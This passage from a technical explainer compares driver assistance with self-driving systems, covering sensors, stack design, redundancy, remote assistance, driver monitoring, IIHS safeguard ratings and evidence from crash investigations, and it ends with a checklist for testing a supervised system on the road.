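The system then needs three measurements: how far the car is from the middle of the lane, the angle between the car and the path, and how sharply the road bends. A simple controller steers enough to follow the bend and adds corrections for the distance and the angle. It repeats this many times a second.

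At high speed, a small error in direction can quickly take a car to the edge of its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres on each side. If it points one degree away from its path at 30 m/s, it drifts sideways by about half a metre per second and reaches the line in about 1.5 seconds.

**Lane departure prevention**, which J3016 calls lane keeping assistance, steers slightly or brakes lightly when the car is about to cross a line without the indicator on. A car with only this function can wander within its lane, and the driver must steer through every bend. Lane departure warning uses the same measurements but only alerts the driver, for instance by vibrating the steering wheel.

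**Lane centering** is the more convincing of the two on a long bend because it steers continuously, but it also depends more on seeing the lane lines clearly. BlueCruise needs visible markings on both sides of the lane, a minimum lane width, and bends that are not too tight.

A closed or narrowed lane usually switches BlueCruise off, but roadworks alone do not. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with narrower lanes, but the lines were clear and the lanes were still wide enough for the system to operate. It kept the car in its lane until the car hit the stopped vehicle, so accurate steering is not evidence that the system has detected what is ahead.

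### Other failures and how they appear to the driver

Volvo's owner's manual page *Radar sensor* lists several weaknesses of adaptive cruise control, including late detection of vehicles that cut in. Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that sun, fog and heavy rain can cause false readings. Mueller says lane systems have trouble on poorly marked and snow-covered roads. The table also shows how these failures usually happen and what a driver may notice.

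| Situation | Cause | What the driver may notice |
|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in close ahead | It enters the radar's narrow field of view late | No response at first, then sudden braking |
| A motorcycle, or a car at the edge of the lane | A weak echo, or a position outside the estimated path | The car keeps its speed or accelerates |
| A bend with traffic in the next lane | The radar points straight ahead while the road turns | Braking for a car in another lane, or loss of the target |
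| Worn or snow-covered lines | The camera finds too little contrast | The lane symbol disappears and the steering help stops |
| Old and new lines at roadworks | The software follows the wrong line | A steady pull towards a barrier or another lane |
| A sharp curve | The bend needs more steering than the system may apply | The car drifts towards the outside of the bend |
| Low sun | Glare washes out part of the image | Steering help comes and goes |
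| Heavy rain or slush | Water or dirt blocks the radar or camera | A sensor warning, or late detection without one |

The cut-in is the most common of these in ordinary traffic. At 30 m/s, a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead leaves a time gap of 0.67 seconds, below ISO's minimum setting. ISO allows this briefly if the system then restores the gap. If the following car goes 2 m/s slower than the one ahead, getting back to 50 metres takes 15 seconds, and a driver who finds that too long has to brake.

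UN Regulation 171's limit on sideways acceleration gives a rough guide to how sharp a curve the system can take at a given speed. At 30 m/s, a car reaches the limit on a bend with a radius of 300 metres. On a tighter bend the car has to slow down, and if the system does not brake, the driver must.

A warning light or a missing lane symbol alerts the driver to a change, but the driver gets no such signal when the system follows the wrong line or misses a stopped car, because the system is working normally with the information it has.

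### What these functions do not attempt

ISO 15622 describes adaptive cruise control as a function for highways that are closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. An older version of Volvo's *Radar sensor* tells drivers not to use the function in city traffic, at junctions, on slip roads or on slippery surfaces, and says that it does not brake for people, animals or oncoming vehicles. Newer systems can do more (Ford's, for example, also detects bicycles), but the basic functions still do not cover several parts of driving.

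Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping do not deal with right of way or traffic signals. The time-gap rule uses only distances and speeds. If the car ahead crosses a junction just before the light turns red, basic adaptive cruise control will follow it through the red light. If that car stops at the light, the system may stop behind it, which can make it seem to have recognised the signal.

Basic systems also don't detect **other people's intentions**. A human driver may ease off early after seeing another car's indicator, its turned front wheel or its driver looking over one shoulder, whereas a basic system reacts once the car has started to move into its path.

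Drivers also cannot rely on them to **stop safely after a fault**, because they depend on the driver to take over. BlueCruise can brake to 10 km/h or to a complete stop if the driver ignores repeated alerts to look at the road, but that does not mean it can find a safe place to stop when its own sensors or steering fail.

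## How a self-driving stack is built, and what it has that driver assistance lacks

An "unprotected" left turn, made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, requires most of what adaptive cruise control and lane centering leave to the driver. The car has to give way, judge what other people will do and cross a junction with no lane lines to follow.

### One left turn, stage by stage

Suppose a car is waiting at a green light to make this turn in a US city. The oncoming cars have passed, but a cyclist is approaching from the opposite direction at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), 30 metres from the point where the two paths cross. The car must travel 12 metres to clear the cyclist's path. If it accelerates from rest at 1.5 m/s², this takes 4 seconds.

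*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual functions of a driving stack as sensing, perception, localisation, planning and control. The table adds prediction, which many stacks run as a separate stage before planning.

| Stage | Receives | Produces | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser reflections, radio echoes, sound | Images, 3D points, distances, speeds | Raw data that include the cyclist |
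| Localisation | Sensor data, satellite positioning, motion sensors, often a map | The car's own position, direction and speed | The car is stationary in the left-turn lane |
| Perception | Sensor data and the car's position | Objects with positions and speeds; free and occupied space | A cyclist 30 m from the crossing point, at 6 m/s |
| Prediction | Objects, their recent movement, the road layout | Possible future paths, with probabilities | 90% straight on, 10% turning off |
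| Planning | Predictions, traffic rules, the route | A trajectory: where the car should be at each moment | Wait, then turn behind the cyclist |
| Control | The trajectory and the car's actual movement | Steering, braking and motor commands | Hold the brake, then follow the curve |

At a steady speed, the cyclist reaches the crossing point after 5 seconds, one second after the car clears it. If the cyclist speeds up to 8 m/s, the time falls to 3.75 seconds and the car is still in the way. A cautious planner therefore has the car wait, even though going would most likely be safe.

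Perception alone is not enough, because an empty road is not always safe. Ullrich and colleagues compare a clear motorway lane with an equally clear street beside a school, where children may be about to step out between parked vehicles. A map of free space looks much the same in both cases, so the system has to work out what the situation means. In their judgement, human drivers are still better at this.

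Prediction and planning also affect each other. If the software assumes that the cyclist will brake when the car starts to turn, the car may go first. If it assumes that the cyclist will keep going, the car may wait through the whole green light. Ullrich and colleagues report that the first assumption makes a car drive more aggressively and the second makes it more passive, so researchers are trying to combine prediction and planning.

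Autoware, an open-source stack, follows the traditional division of tasks. Stacks of this type detect objects, place them on a map of the surroundings, plan a feasible route through it and convert the route into commands (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*).

### Separate modules or one network

A design with separate stages is called modular. An end-to-end design replaces some or all of those stages with a neural network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or directly to steering and braking. Tesla calls its approach end-to-end and describes the core of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a network that learns to imitate good human driving.

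The main argument for end-to-end design is that developers train the whole network on the final driving result, so every part of it can adapt to that result. In a modular stack, engineers decide what each stage passes on, and later stages can't use anything they leave out. For example, if perception assigns a 45% probability that a shape beside a parked van is a cyclist, but its threshold for reporting an object is 50%, the planner treats the lane as empty. An end-to-end network can retain that weak evidence and make the car wait. It can also learn from cues that engineers never defined, such as a cyclist looking over one shoulder.

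In a modular design, engineers can test and update one module without re-examining the whole stack, provided each module has a fixed interface and meets its specification. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that as perception, prediction and planning increasingly depend on each other, modules that each pass their own tests can still work badly together.

The difference is clearest after a mistake. Suppose the car turns in front of the cyclist, who has to brake hard. With a modular stack, engineers can look in the logs for the stage that went wrong:

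- Did perception report a cyclist, with the right position and speed?
- Did prediction include the path the cyclist took?
- Did planning choose to go although the prediction showed a conflict?
- Did control follow the planned trajectory?

A pure end-to-end network gives engineers only its input and output to examine. They can change the recorded scene, such as by removing a cyclist, and see whether the trajectory changes. They can also train the network to list objects alongside its trajectory, but the list does not prove that the network used those objects to choose the trajectory.

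In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, objects that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. This is a reason to check the output of any learned model, including Waymo's own and those inside modular stacks, before the car acts on it.

### The mixed designs of 2025 and 2026

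Waymo now combines the two designs. The company's own *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces a list of objects. A vision-language model, which links images to general knowledge about the world, interprets unusual scenes. A "world decoder" predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows one decoder producing both the driving actions and the predictions about other road users.

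Between these parts, the model passes both readable information, such as objects and road layout, and embeddings, long lists of numbers that a network has learned to use as a summary. The embeddings can preserve the weak evidence of a cyclist, and engineers can check the readable information. During training, corrections pass back from the final output through all the parts, as in an end-to-end network.

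The vision-language model interprets the meaning of a scene. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may still be physically clear, so distance measurements alone would allow the car to pass, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Such models are too slow to control a car in real time, so the encoder handles immediate reactions.

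A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer applies physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks a path that risks a collision. In the left turn, it should reject a trajectory that crosses the cyclist's path too early. Waymo calls the layer independent, but how much protection it adds depends on its inputs. If it relies on the same list of objects as the planner and the cyclist is missing from that list, it will miss the cyclist too.

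"End-to-end" can therefore mean that developers trained all the parts together, or that the system produces no human-readable information between sensor input and steering. Waymo's model fits the first meaning but not the second. A company that uses the term should say which meaning it intends.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture from their reflections. Waymo (2024) gives the sensor counts for its sixth-generation vehicle system, and Waymo (2026) describes the version that has since begun operating without a human driver.

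| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Waymo, sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras facing outwards | 8 | 13 |
| Lidar units | None | 4 |
| Radar units | None | 6 |
| Other sensors | Satellite positioning, motion sensors, cabin camera | Microphones for sirens and railway crossings |
| Computer | Tesla's own chip | Waymo's own chips, with duplicate computing |
| When the system cannot go on | The driver takes over | The system stops the car safely |

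Supporters of camera-only driving, including Tesla, point out that people drive mainly by sight and that road builders design signs, signals and markings for human eyes. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, and a large fleet can supply a lot of training data. Using only cameras also avoids conflicts between sensor types. If radar indicates an obstacle where the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can make the car miss a hazard or brake needlessly.

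The main argument for adding lidar and radar to cameras is that a camera records direction and brightness but does not measure distance. Software has to infer distance from an object's apparent size, its position on the road and its movement between images. Suppose a cyclist approaching at 6 metres per second is 27 metres away, but the software estimates 30. The cyclist will arrive in 4.5 seconds instead of 5, so a car that planned for a one-second margin has only half a second. Lidar measures the distance directly and works in the dark. Radar measures how fast the cyclist is approaching and works in fog and heavy rain.

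The comparison with human eyes is also incomplete. It shows that vision can be enough when combined with a human understanding of the scene, but not that current software has that understanding.

Waymo goes further and says its data make it "clear" that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. But Waymo's cars had lidar and radar throughout, so its mileage is evidence that cameras, lidar and radar work together in its service, and cannot show whether cameras alone would be enough. A better argument for extra sensors is that different types fail for different reasons. Low sun can affect every camera facing it but does not affect radar. This kind of weakness is the subject of NHTSA's engineering analysis of how Tesla's system detects glare.

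The argument about cost is becoming weaker. Waymo reports that lidar prices have fallen sharply over five years and that affordable units increasingly appear in consumer cars. Its sixth-generation system uses fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one because each 17-megapixel camera covers more of the scene in detail. The number of cameras alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. It also matters whether the car can clean its cameras, as Waymo's can.

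### Maps and computing power

A detailed map can contain the position of every lane, stop line and traffic light. Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with such maps to work out exactly where they are, according to Automotive Dive. In the left turn, the map shows which signal applies to the car and where to expect a cycle lane, even if a lorry hides it.

The objection to maps is that they are expensive to make and go out of date. A car that relies on an old map may drive into a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. Waymo therefore treats the map as one input among several, a "prior" that live sensor data can override, and updates it continuously. This is sensible, but it works only if the system recognises that the road has changed.

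A company that relies on detailed maps must also map each new area before it can start service there, whereas a supervised system that needs less detail can be available across a country at once. This wider coverage is weak evidence of reliability, because the driver is responsible for correcting the system's mistakes everywhere.

Computing power limits how large a model the car can run. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a better answer that arrives late may be useless. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour quickly enough for use in the car. Advertised operations per second are a weak guide to what a system can do, since they do not measure software quality or indicate whether a second computer can take over.

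### Duplicated steering, braking and power

In most cars with driver assistance, the driver is the backup for the machinery. If the automatic braking electronics fail, the driver can still press the pedal. A driverless car needs a backup system for braking, as well as for steering, computing and electrical power.

Suppose a brake unit fails once every 100,000 hours of driving, longer than most people will ever drive. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day covers 30,000 hours a day, so a unit somewhere in the fleet fails about every three days. If each car had a second, independent unit, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, or about once in 900 years for this fleet.

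The figure holds only if the two units fail independently. If they share a fuse or the same software error, one event can disable both. Buyers and officials should therefore ask whether there are two units and what they have in common.

Automotive Dive reports that Waymo's sixth-generation system has backup steering and braking. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that its computers, sensors and software are also redundant. These are the company's descriptions, and they do not include failure rates.

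### Fallback in a driverless car

A self-driving system has to detect its own faults. Some are easy to find, such as when a camera stops sending images or a computer fails to answer a regular signal. Others require a comparison, for example when lidar shows an object that the cameras do not. The system must also detect when it is reaching the edge of its operational design domain, for example at the boundary of the mapped area, in heavier rain than it can handle or at a closed road.

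The self-driving system then chooses a stop the car can still carry out. If one of two computers fails, the car may be able to drive to a car park. If it loses most of its forward view, pulling over at once may be safer. If it can no longer steer reliably, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the only option. The choice also depends on where the car is, because a stop reasonable on a quiet street could be dangerous on a motorway, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station.

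A stopped car can also become a hazard to others, for instance by blocking a junction that emergency vehicles need. New Californian rules let emergency officials tell a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car that can no longer drive cannot leave, so someone has to be able to move it by hand or tow it away.

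It is worse if the system fails to detect the problem, because the fallback then never begins. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

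Waymo said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but similar ones in May had already led to a pause and corrective action. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributes the earlier cases to software that either gave priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the work zone. The cars had cameras, radar, lidar and detailed maps, so extra hardware did not solve the problem.

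### Remote advice and remote driving

Staff in a remote centre may advise a driverless car or drive it in real time. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates remote assistants from remote drivers in its definitions, as SAE International does.

This matters mainly because of delay. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver and the command takes as long to return, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the person reacts. Advice can still be useful after such a delay, provided that the car checks it against the current scene.

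The companies set different limits:

- Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not allow remote driving at all. If nobody answers a request for help, the lorry should still be able to pull off the road safely, writes Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.
- Waymo says its staff only advise. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training.
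- Tesla allows staff to drive its robotaxis directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's letter to the senator. They can take control only when the car is stationary or almost stationary.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, too many for anyone to watch continuously, but the cars could still ask for help often. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week in February, so each hour the fleet covered about 340 miles per assistant on duty. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, the assistants could handle one about every three miles.

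The true frequency of requests for remote help is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned declined to give it. Waymo argues that the raw number would mislead because its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. It could address this by publishing both the number of requests and how often advice changed what a car did.

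The companies also say that their systems will reject unsafe advice. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The safeguard has a weakness because a car requests help when its software has low confidence, which is also when the software is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

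### Where the old division has blurred

A few years ago, the two kinds of technology were fairly easy to tell apart. Driver assistance followed lane lines and the vehicle ahead, while self-driving cars had lidar on the roof and software for city streets. Now some consumer cars run large learned models that can make a left turn, and some have lidar. Tesla offers both a supervised system for owners and, since June 2025, a ride service in Austin that it calls fully autonomous. The launch of that service doesn't settle whether the company's approach works.

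A supervised car and a driverless one might therefore wait for the same cyclist and follow almost the same curve, but they differ when something goes wrong. If the supervised car's computer fails halfway through the turn, its driver has to finish the manoeuvre, whereas a driverless car must be able to respond to such a failure itself. A Tesla's system slows the car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention, but this responds to a failure by the driver rather than by the system.

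The developer of a driverless car also has to show where the system works. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in the state, has a map of the area in Northern California where Waymo is approved to operate.

Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. It must also prepare a safety case. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours, so the mileage requirement is modest, and much depends on how carefully officials examine the safety case.

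Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the idea of gradually improving driver assistance until it can drive alone. It argues that a human supervisor handles situations that the system must eventually handle by itself. The argument is plausible, but Waymo has an obvious interest in making it, and it does not prove that a company starting from driver assistance cannot succeed. Such a company would still have to add the missing backups and fallback, and then test the system without the supervisor.

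### Features to look for

| Feature | What to check | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Types, coverage, cleaning, and what happens when one is blocked | Owner's manual; developer's technical description |
| Driving software | Whether engineers can inspect objects and predictions, and whether a separate checker has its own inputs | Technical papers; source code for open stacks such as Autoware |
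| Backup systems | Second steering, braking, computing and power supplies, and what they share | Developer's safety report; safety case, if public |
| Operational design domain | Roads, speeds and weather, and how the system detects the limits | Owner's manual for consumer cars; permits and CPUC filings for Californian services |
| Safe stop | Where the car can stop, and whether it needs a remote connection to do so | Safety report; plans for police and fire crews |
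| Remote staff | Advice or driving, speed limits, delay and frequency of help | Company letters to Senator Markey; California DMV rules |
| Failures in service | System failures, immobilised cars, recalls and restrictions | California DMV reports; NHTSA recall records |

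## How to check the driver's part in a supervised system

A supervised system depends on its driver to catch its mistakes, but drivers sometimes fail to. So a claim that such a car is safe is also a claim about how reliably drivers watch it.

### The driver as a component with a failure rate

Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver fails to correct one mistake in 100. One mistake goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. An update reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and now fails to correct one in ten, so one mistake still goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. These figures are invented, and real drivers may relax more or less than this, but any estimate of a supervised system's safety needs both the system's mistake rate and the share of mistakes the driver fails to correct.

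At 67 mph, 10,000 miles take about 150 hours, during which the car appears to handle everything. The driver pays less attention, trusts the car more and gets no practice at taking over. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) connects this problem with the "irony of automation", an idea from a 1983 paper by Bainbridge. Automation that should relieve people leaves them constantly watching a machine they do not fully control.

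The review by Mukherjee and colleagues includes 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues held with Tesla users. Some users deliberately got around the check for hands on the wheel. Others used the system in unsafe places because they lacked experience or did not understand its limits. Mukherjee and colleagues blame the design of the systems more than reckless drivers, which is more convincing for the inexperienced users than for those who got around the check. Interviews can show how misuse happens but do not measure how common it is.

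Professionals find supervision difficult too. The review also describes a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who braked or steered before trouble developed, took over early and relied on advice from their peers. Most owners have neither a safety driver's training nor colleagues to advise them, so a test fleet's results are weak evidence of how well owners will supervise the same software.

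### How far the car travels before anyone responds

To take over, a driver has to notice a problem, understand that the system will not deal with it, and brake or steer. Someone driving by hand knows they have to brake for a queue ahead, but a driver supervising the system may wait to see whether the car brakes, and the gap shrinks while they wait.

Suppose a driver watching the road takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard, and one who has just looked away takes 2 seconds. These times may be too short for a supervised car, because a driver who has had little to do for an hour may also need time to understand the situation.

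Driver monitoring alerts take much longer than the response times. The table adds alert times from IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) and time limits from the test protocol, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). Response times are measured from when the hazard appears, and alert times from when the driver stops paying attention.

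| Event | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Driver watching the road responds (assumed) | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Driver who has just looked away responds (assumed) | 2 s | 60 m |
| Lexus Teammate starts audible and visual alerts | 4 s | 120 m |
| Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist starts them | About 6 s | 180 m |
| IIHS limit for two kinds of alert at once | 10 s | 300 m |
| Lexus Teammate starts an emergency slowdown | 16 s | 480 m |
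| IIHS limit for a third kind of alert or a slowdown | 20 s | 600 m |
| IIHS limit for starting an emergency slowdown | 35 s | 1,050 m |

A stopped car 100 metres ahead is 3.3 seconds away at this speed. Even the fastest alert in the table would come too late for a driver who looked away just as that car came into view. Monitoring can still help by making lapses shorter and rarer, which reduces the chance that one coincides with a hazard.

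### How driver monitoring works and fails

Many cars use sensors in the steering wheel to check for the driver's hands. A torque sensor measures the small twisting force of the hands, and a touch sensor detects contact. Neither can detect where the driver is looking, so other cars have a camera that faces the driver. Software uses the camera's images to estimate the direction of the head and eyes. Tesla's software picks the place where the driver is most likely looking, and the company analysed the software's results at intervals of a tenth of a second.

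If the driver seems inattentive for long enough, the car shows a warning and then adds others, such as a sound, a vibration, a tug on the seat belt or a brief pulse of the brakes. If the driver still does not respond, some systems slow the car, call for help and stay off for the rest of the trip.

Monitoring can fail in several ways:

- A torque sensor may mistake a weight on the wheel for a hand. IIHS tests for this with a five-pound ankle weight.
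- Something may cover the camera or the driver's face. The BMW system that IIHS tested reacted to neither, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver camera.
- Brief glances at the road may reset the timer. Ford's BlueCruise had this weakness, according to the NTSB. If a timer allows five seconds, a driver can look at a screen for four seconds and the road for half a second, over and over, and never get a warning. That driver is looking away 89% of the time.
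- The driver may hold a phone up in line with the road. BlueCruise could not tell the difference, so the driver in the Philadelphia crash could have used a phone without an alert.
- The driver may look at the road without taking it in. Alcohol had impaired the Philadelphia driver, and the direction of someone's gaze does not reveal that.

The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away from the road, probably at the navigation system, and looked back too briefly to detect the stopped car. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short distractions over a longer period and detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

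### The IIHS safeguards ratings

In March 2024 IIHS published ratings of 14 systems, based on how well they keep drivers involved and discourage misuse. None was rated good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and eleven were poor. IIHS's table still listed only these 14 results in January 2026, and IIHS announced no new ones in its news from May to October.

The ratings use penalty points. Weak driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures can each cost a system 30 points. It can lose another 50 if it works without a fastened seat belt, automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention. The remaining 20 points concern three questions:

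- Does the car change lanes without the driver's confirmation?
- Does it set off again after a long stop, or while the driver is looking away?
- Does lane centering switch off when the driver steers?

A total of up to 9 points is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. The table shows the points for six systems, calculated from their published category ratings.

| System tested | Monitoring | Reminders | Emergency | Safety features | Other | Total |
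|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 21, acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 45, marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 46, marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50, poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 5 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 3 | 73, poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 30 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 110, poor |

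The overall rating leaves out large differences. ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal rating by one point. BlueCruise would have been rated acceptable without its penalty for safety features, and only Ford's two systems did better than marginal in driver monitoring. Yet the NTSB found serious gaps in Ford's monitoring. The IIHS test would miss one of them because the test driver looks down continuously, while the San Antonio driver kept glancing up.

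The results are also old. The Tesla software predates the December 2023 recall, and later updates may have changed other systems too. IIHS tests on straight, well-marked roads in daylight and good weather, and in most tests it counts the worst of three attempts. The ratings therefore describe particular models and software versions under easy conditions. They are most useful now as a list of features to check in a newer car.

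### Letting the driver steer without switching off

How a system responds when the driver steers matters because the driver may want to move over slightly within the lane, for example to leave more room for a lorry. Some systems keep lane centering on and share the steering with the driver, while others stop centering.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla vehicles who regularly used such systems. The owners watched videos from the driver's point of view. In one, the road was clear. In the others, the car passed a pickup with a trailer that was either steady but touching the lane line or weaving in and out of its lane.

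Ford and Nissan systems share the steering with the driver. When asked about passing the steady pickup, owners of these systems were 40% less likely than owners of the other two makes to say they would drive hands-free, and 26% more likely to say they would steer to one side. For the weaving pickup, the figures were 48% and 29%. For the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about using their hands.

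Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system. Each group in the comparison included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result. But Ford and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla and General Motors buyers, and the survey recorded what owners said they would do, not what they did.

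Most owners also believed that their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did, so it is better for a buyer to test this than to ask the previous owner.

### Tesla's evidence on attention

Tesla wants European permission for its cars to start lane changes by themselves, even while they are warning the driver. Its filing therefore includes evidence that drivers pay attention.

One study covers 513 million lane changes with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. In 2.5% of them, the driver had received a monitoring warning, such as a request to hold the wheel, within the previous seven seconds. Requests to look at the road preceded 0.6% of the lane changes.

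Tesla concludes that drivers "remain highly attentive", but the study counts warnings, not lapses in attention. A monitor that never gave a warning would produce a figure of 0%. If the monitor caught only one lapse in four, the true figure would be 10% instead of the reported 2.5%. The study also misses drivers who looked away too briefly to trigger a warning. Even 2.5% amounts to about 13 million lane changes in two months, so what the car does during a warning matters. Tesla could strengthen this evidence by publishing how often its monitor detects distraction in tests where the driver's distraction is already known.

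In the fatigue study of highway driving, the monitor recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with Full Self-Driving and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving. That is 0.44 and 1.34 events per 1,000 miles, so drivers had about one third as many events per mile when using the system. A plausible explanation is that driving with the system is less tiring. But the study covers only about 0.13% of the highway miles that Tesla reports for the system in 2025, so it matters how the company selected those miles.

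Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet studies do not control for the time of day. This could bias the comparison in the system's favour if people drive manually more often late at night, or against it if tired drivers tend to switch the system on. A monitor that relied on signs such as unsteady steering to detect fatigue would miss it while the car steers, because the driver would not show those signs. Checking for fatigue would also miss a driver who is wide awake but reading messages.

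The third study used cameras to track where Tesla's European test drivers looked in the five seconds before a lane change. It covered 16,013 lane changes with the system and 12,294 without. With the system, drivers made at least one relevant check before 92.4% of moves to the left and 91.8% of moves to the right, compared with 90.7% and 81.4% in manual driving.

Tesla overstates its case when it calls this strong evidence against overreliance. The drivers were engineering staff at work, and Tesla trains them to use the system with as little input as possible. Tesla says that ride-along drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but a demonstration drive cannot show how drivers behave after months of ownership either. A look at the car's screen also counted as a check. The screen may show nearby traffic, but the driver may equally be looking at the navigation,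 as in San Antonio.

### Why "engaged" is not a cause

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, whom police later arrested for manslaughter, said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But data from the car show that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

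"Engaged" means only that the system was on. Fortune (2026) reported the finding as a sign that the software was not to blame. That is reasonable with regard to the speed, but in July the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The pedal data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. Tesla lists protection against pressing the wrong pedal among its cars' safety features, so it is fair to ask what that protection did.

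BlueCruise was also engaged in the San Antonio crash, but that driver did nothing. The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, linked it to overreliance on the system, and named the car's failure to detect the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. It would also be a mistake to rule out a system because the driver switched it off one second before impact, since it may still have caused the crash.

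A useful crash report should therefore describe the last seconds in more detail:

- What did the driver do with the pedals and steering wheel?
- What did the system do, and what had it detected?
- Where was the driver looking?
- Which warnings did the car give, and when?

### Checks to make in one drive

The driver should do the check in daylight on a straight, dry dual carriageway with clear lane lines and light traffic, where the manual allows the system to be used. The driver should watch the road throughout and obey every warning while a passenger takes notes. Nobody should copy the IIHS tests that involve looking away, covering the camera or undoing a seat belt. IIHS does these with a second employee watching the road or on a closed track.

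1. **Before setting off, read the manual and the settings menu.** Find out whether the car monitors hands, eyes or both, whether the system works with emergency braking switched off, and what happens if the driver ignores the warnings.
2. **Practise switching the system off.** Use the button and then, with nobody close behind, a light touch of the brake. The passenger notes whether the sound and symbol make the change obvious.
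3. **Hold the wheel lightly without turning it.** If the car asks for hands that are already there, it probably measures force instead of touch.
4. **Steer gently towards one side of the lane, without touching the line.** Check whether lane centering stays on, pauses or switches off, and whether the car makes this clear.
5. **Watch how lane changes begin.** Note whether the car waits for the driver's confirmation. If it does not, the driver has to check the next lane before knowing that the car will move.
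6. **Record every correction.** The passenger writes down what happened, who noticed it first, and whether the driver waited to see what the car would do.
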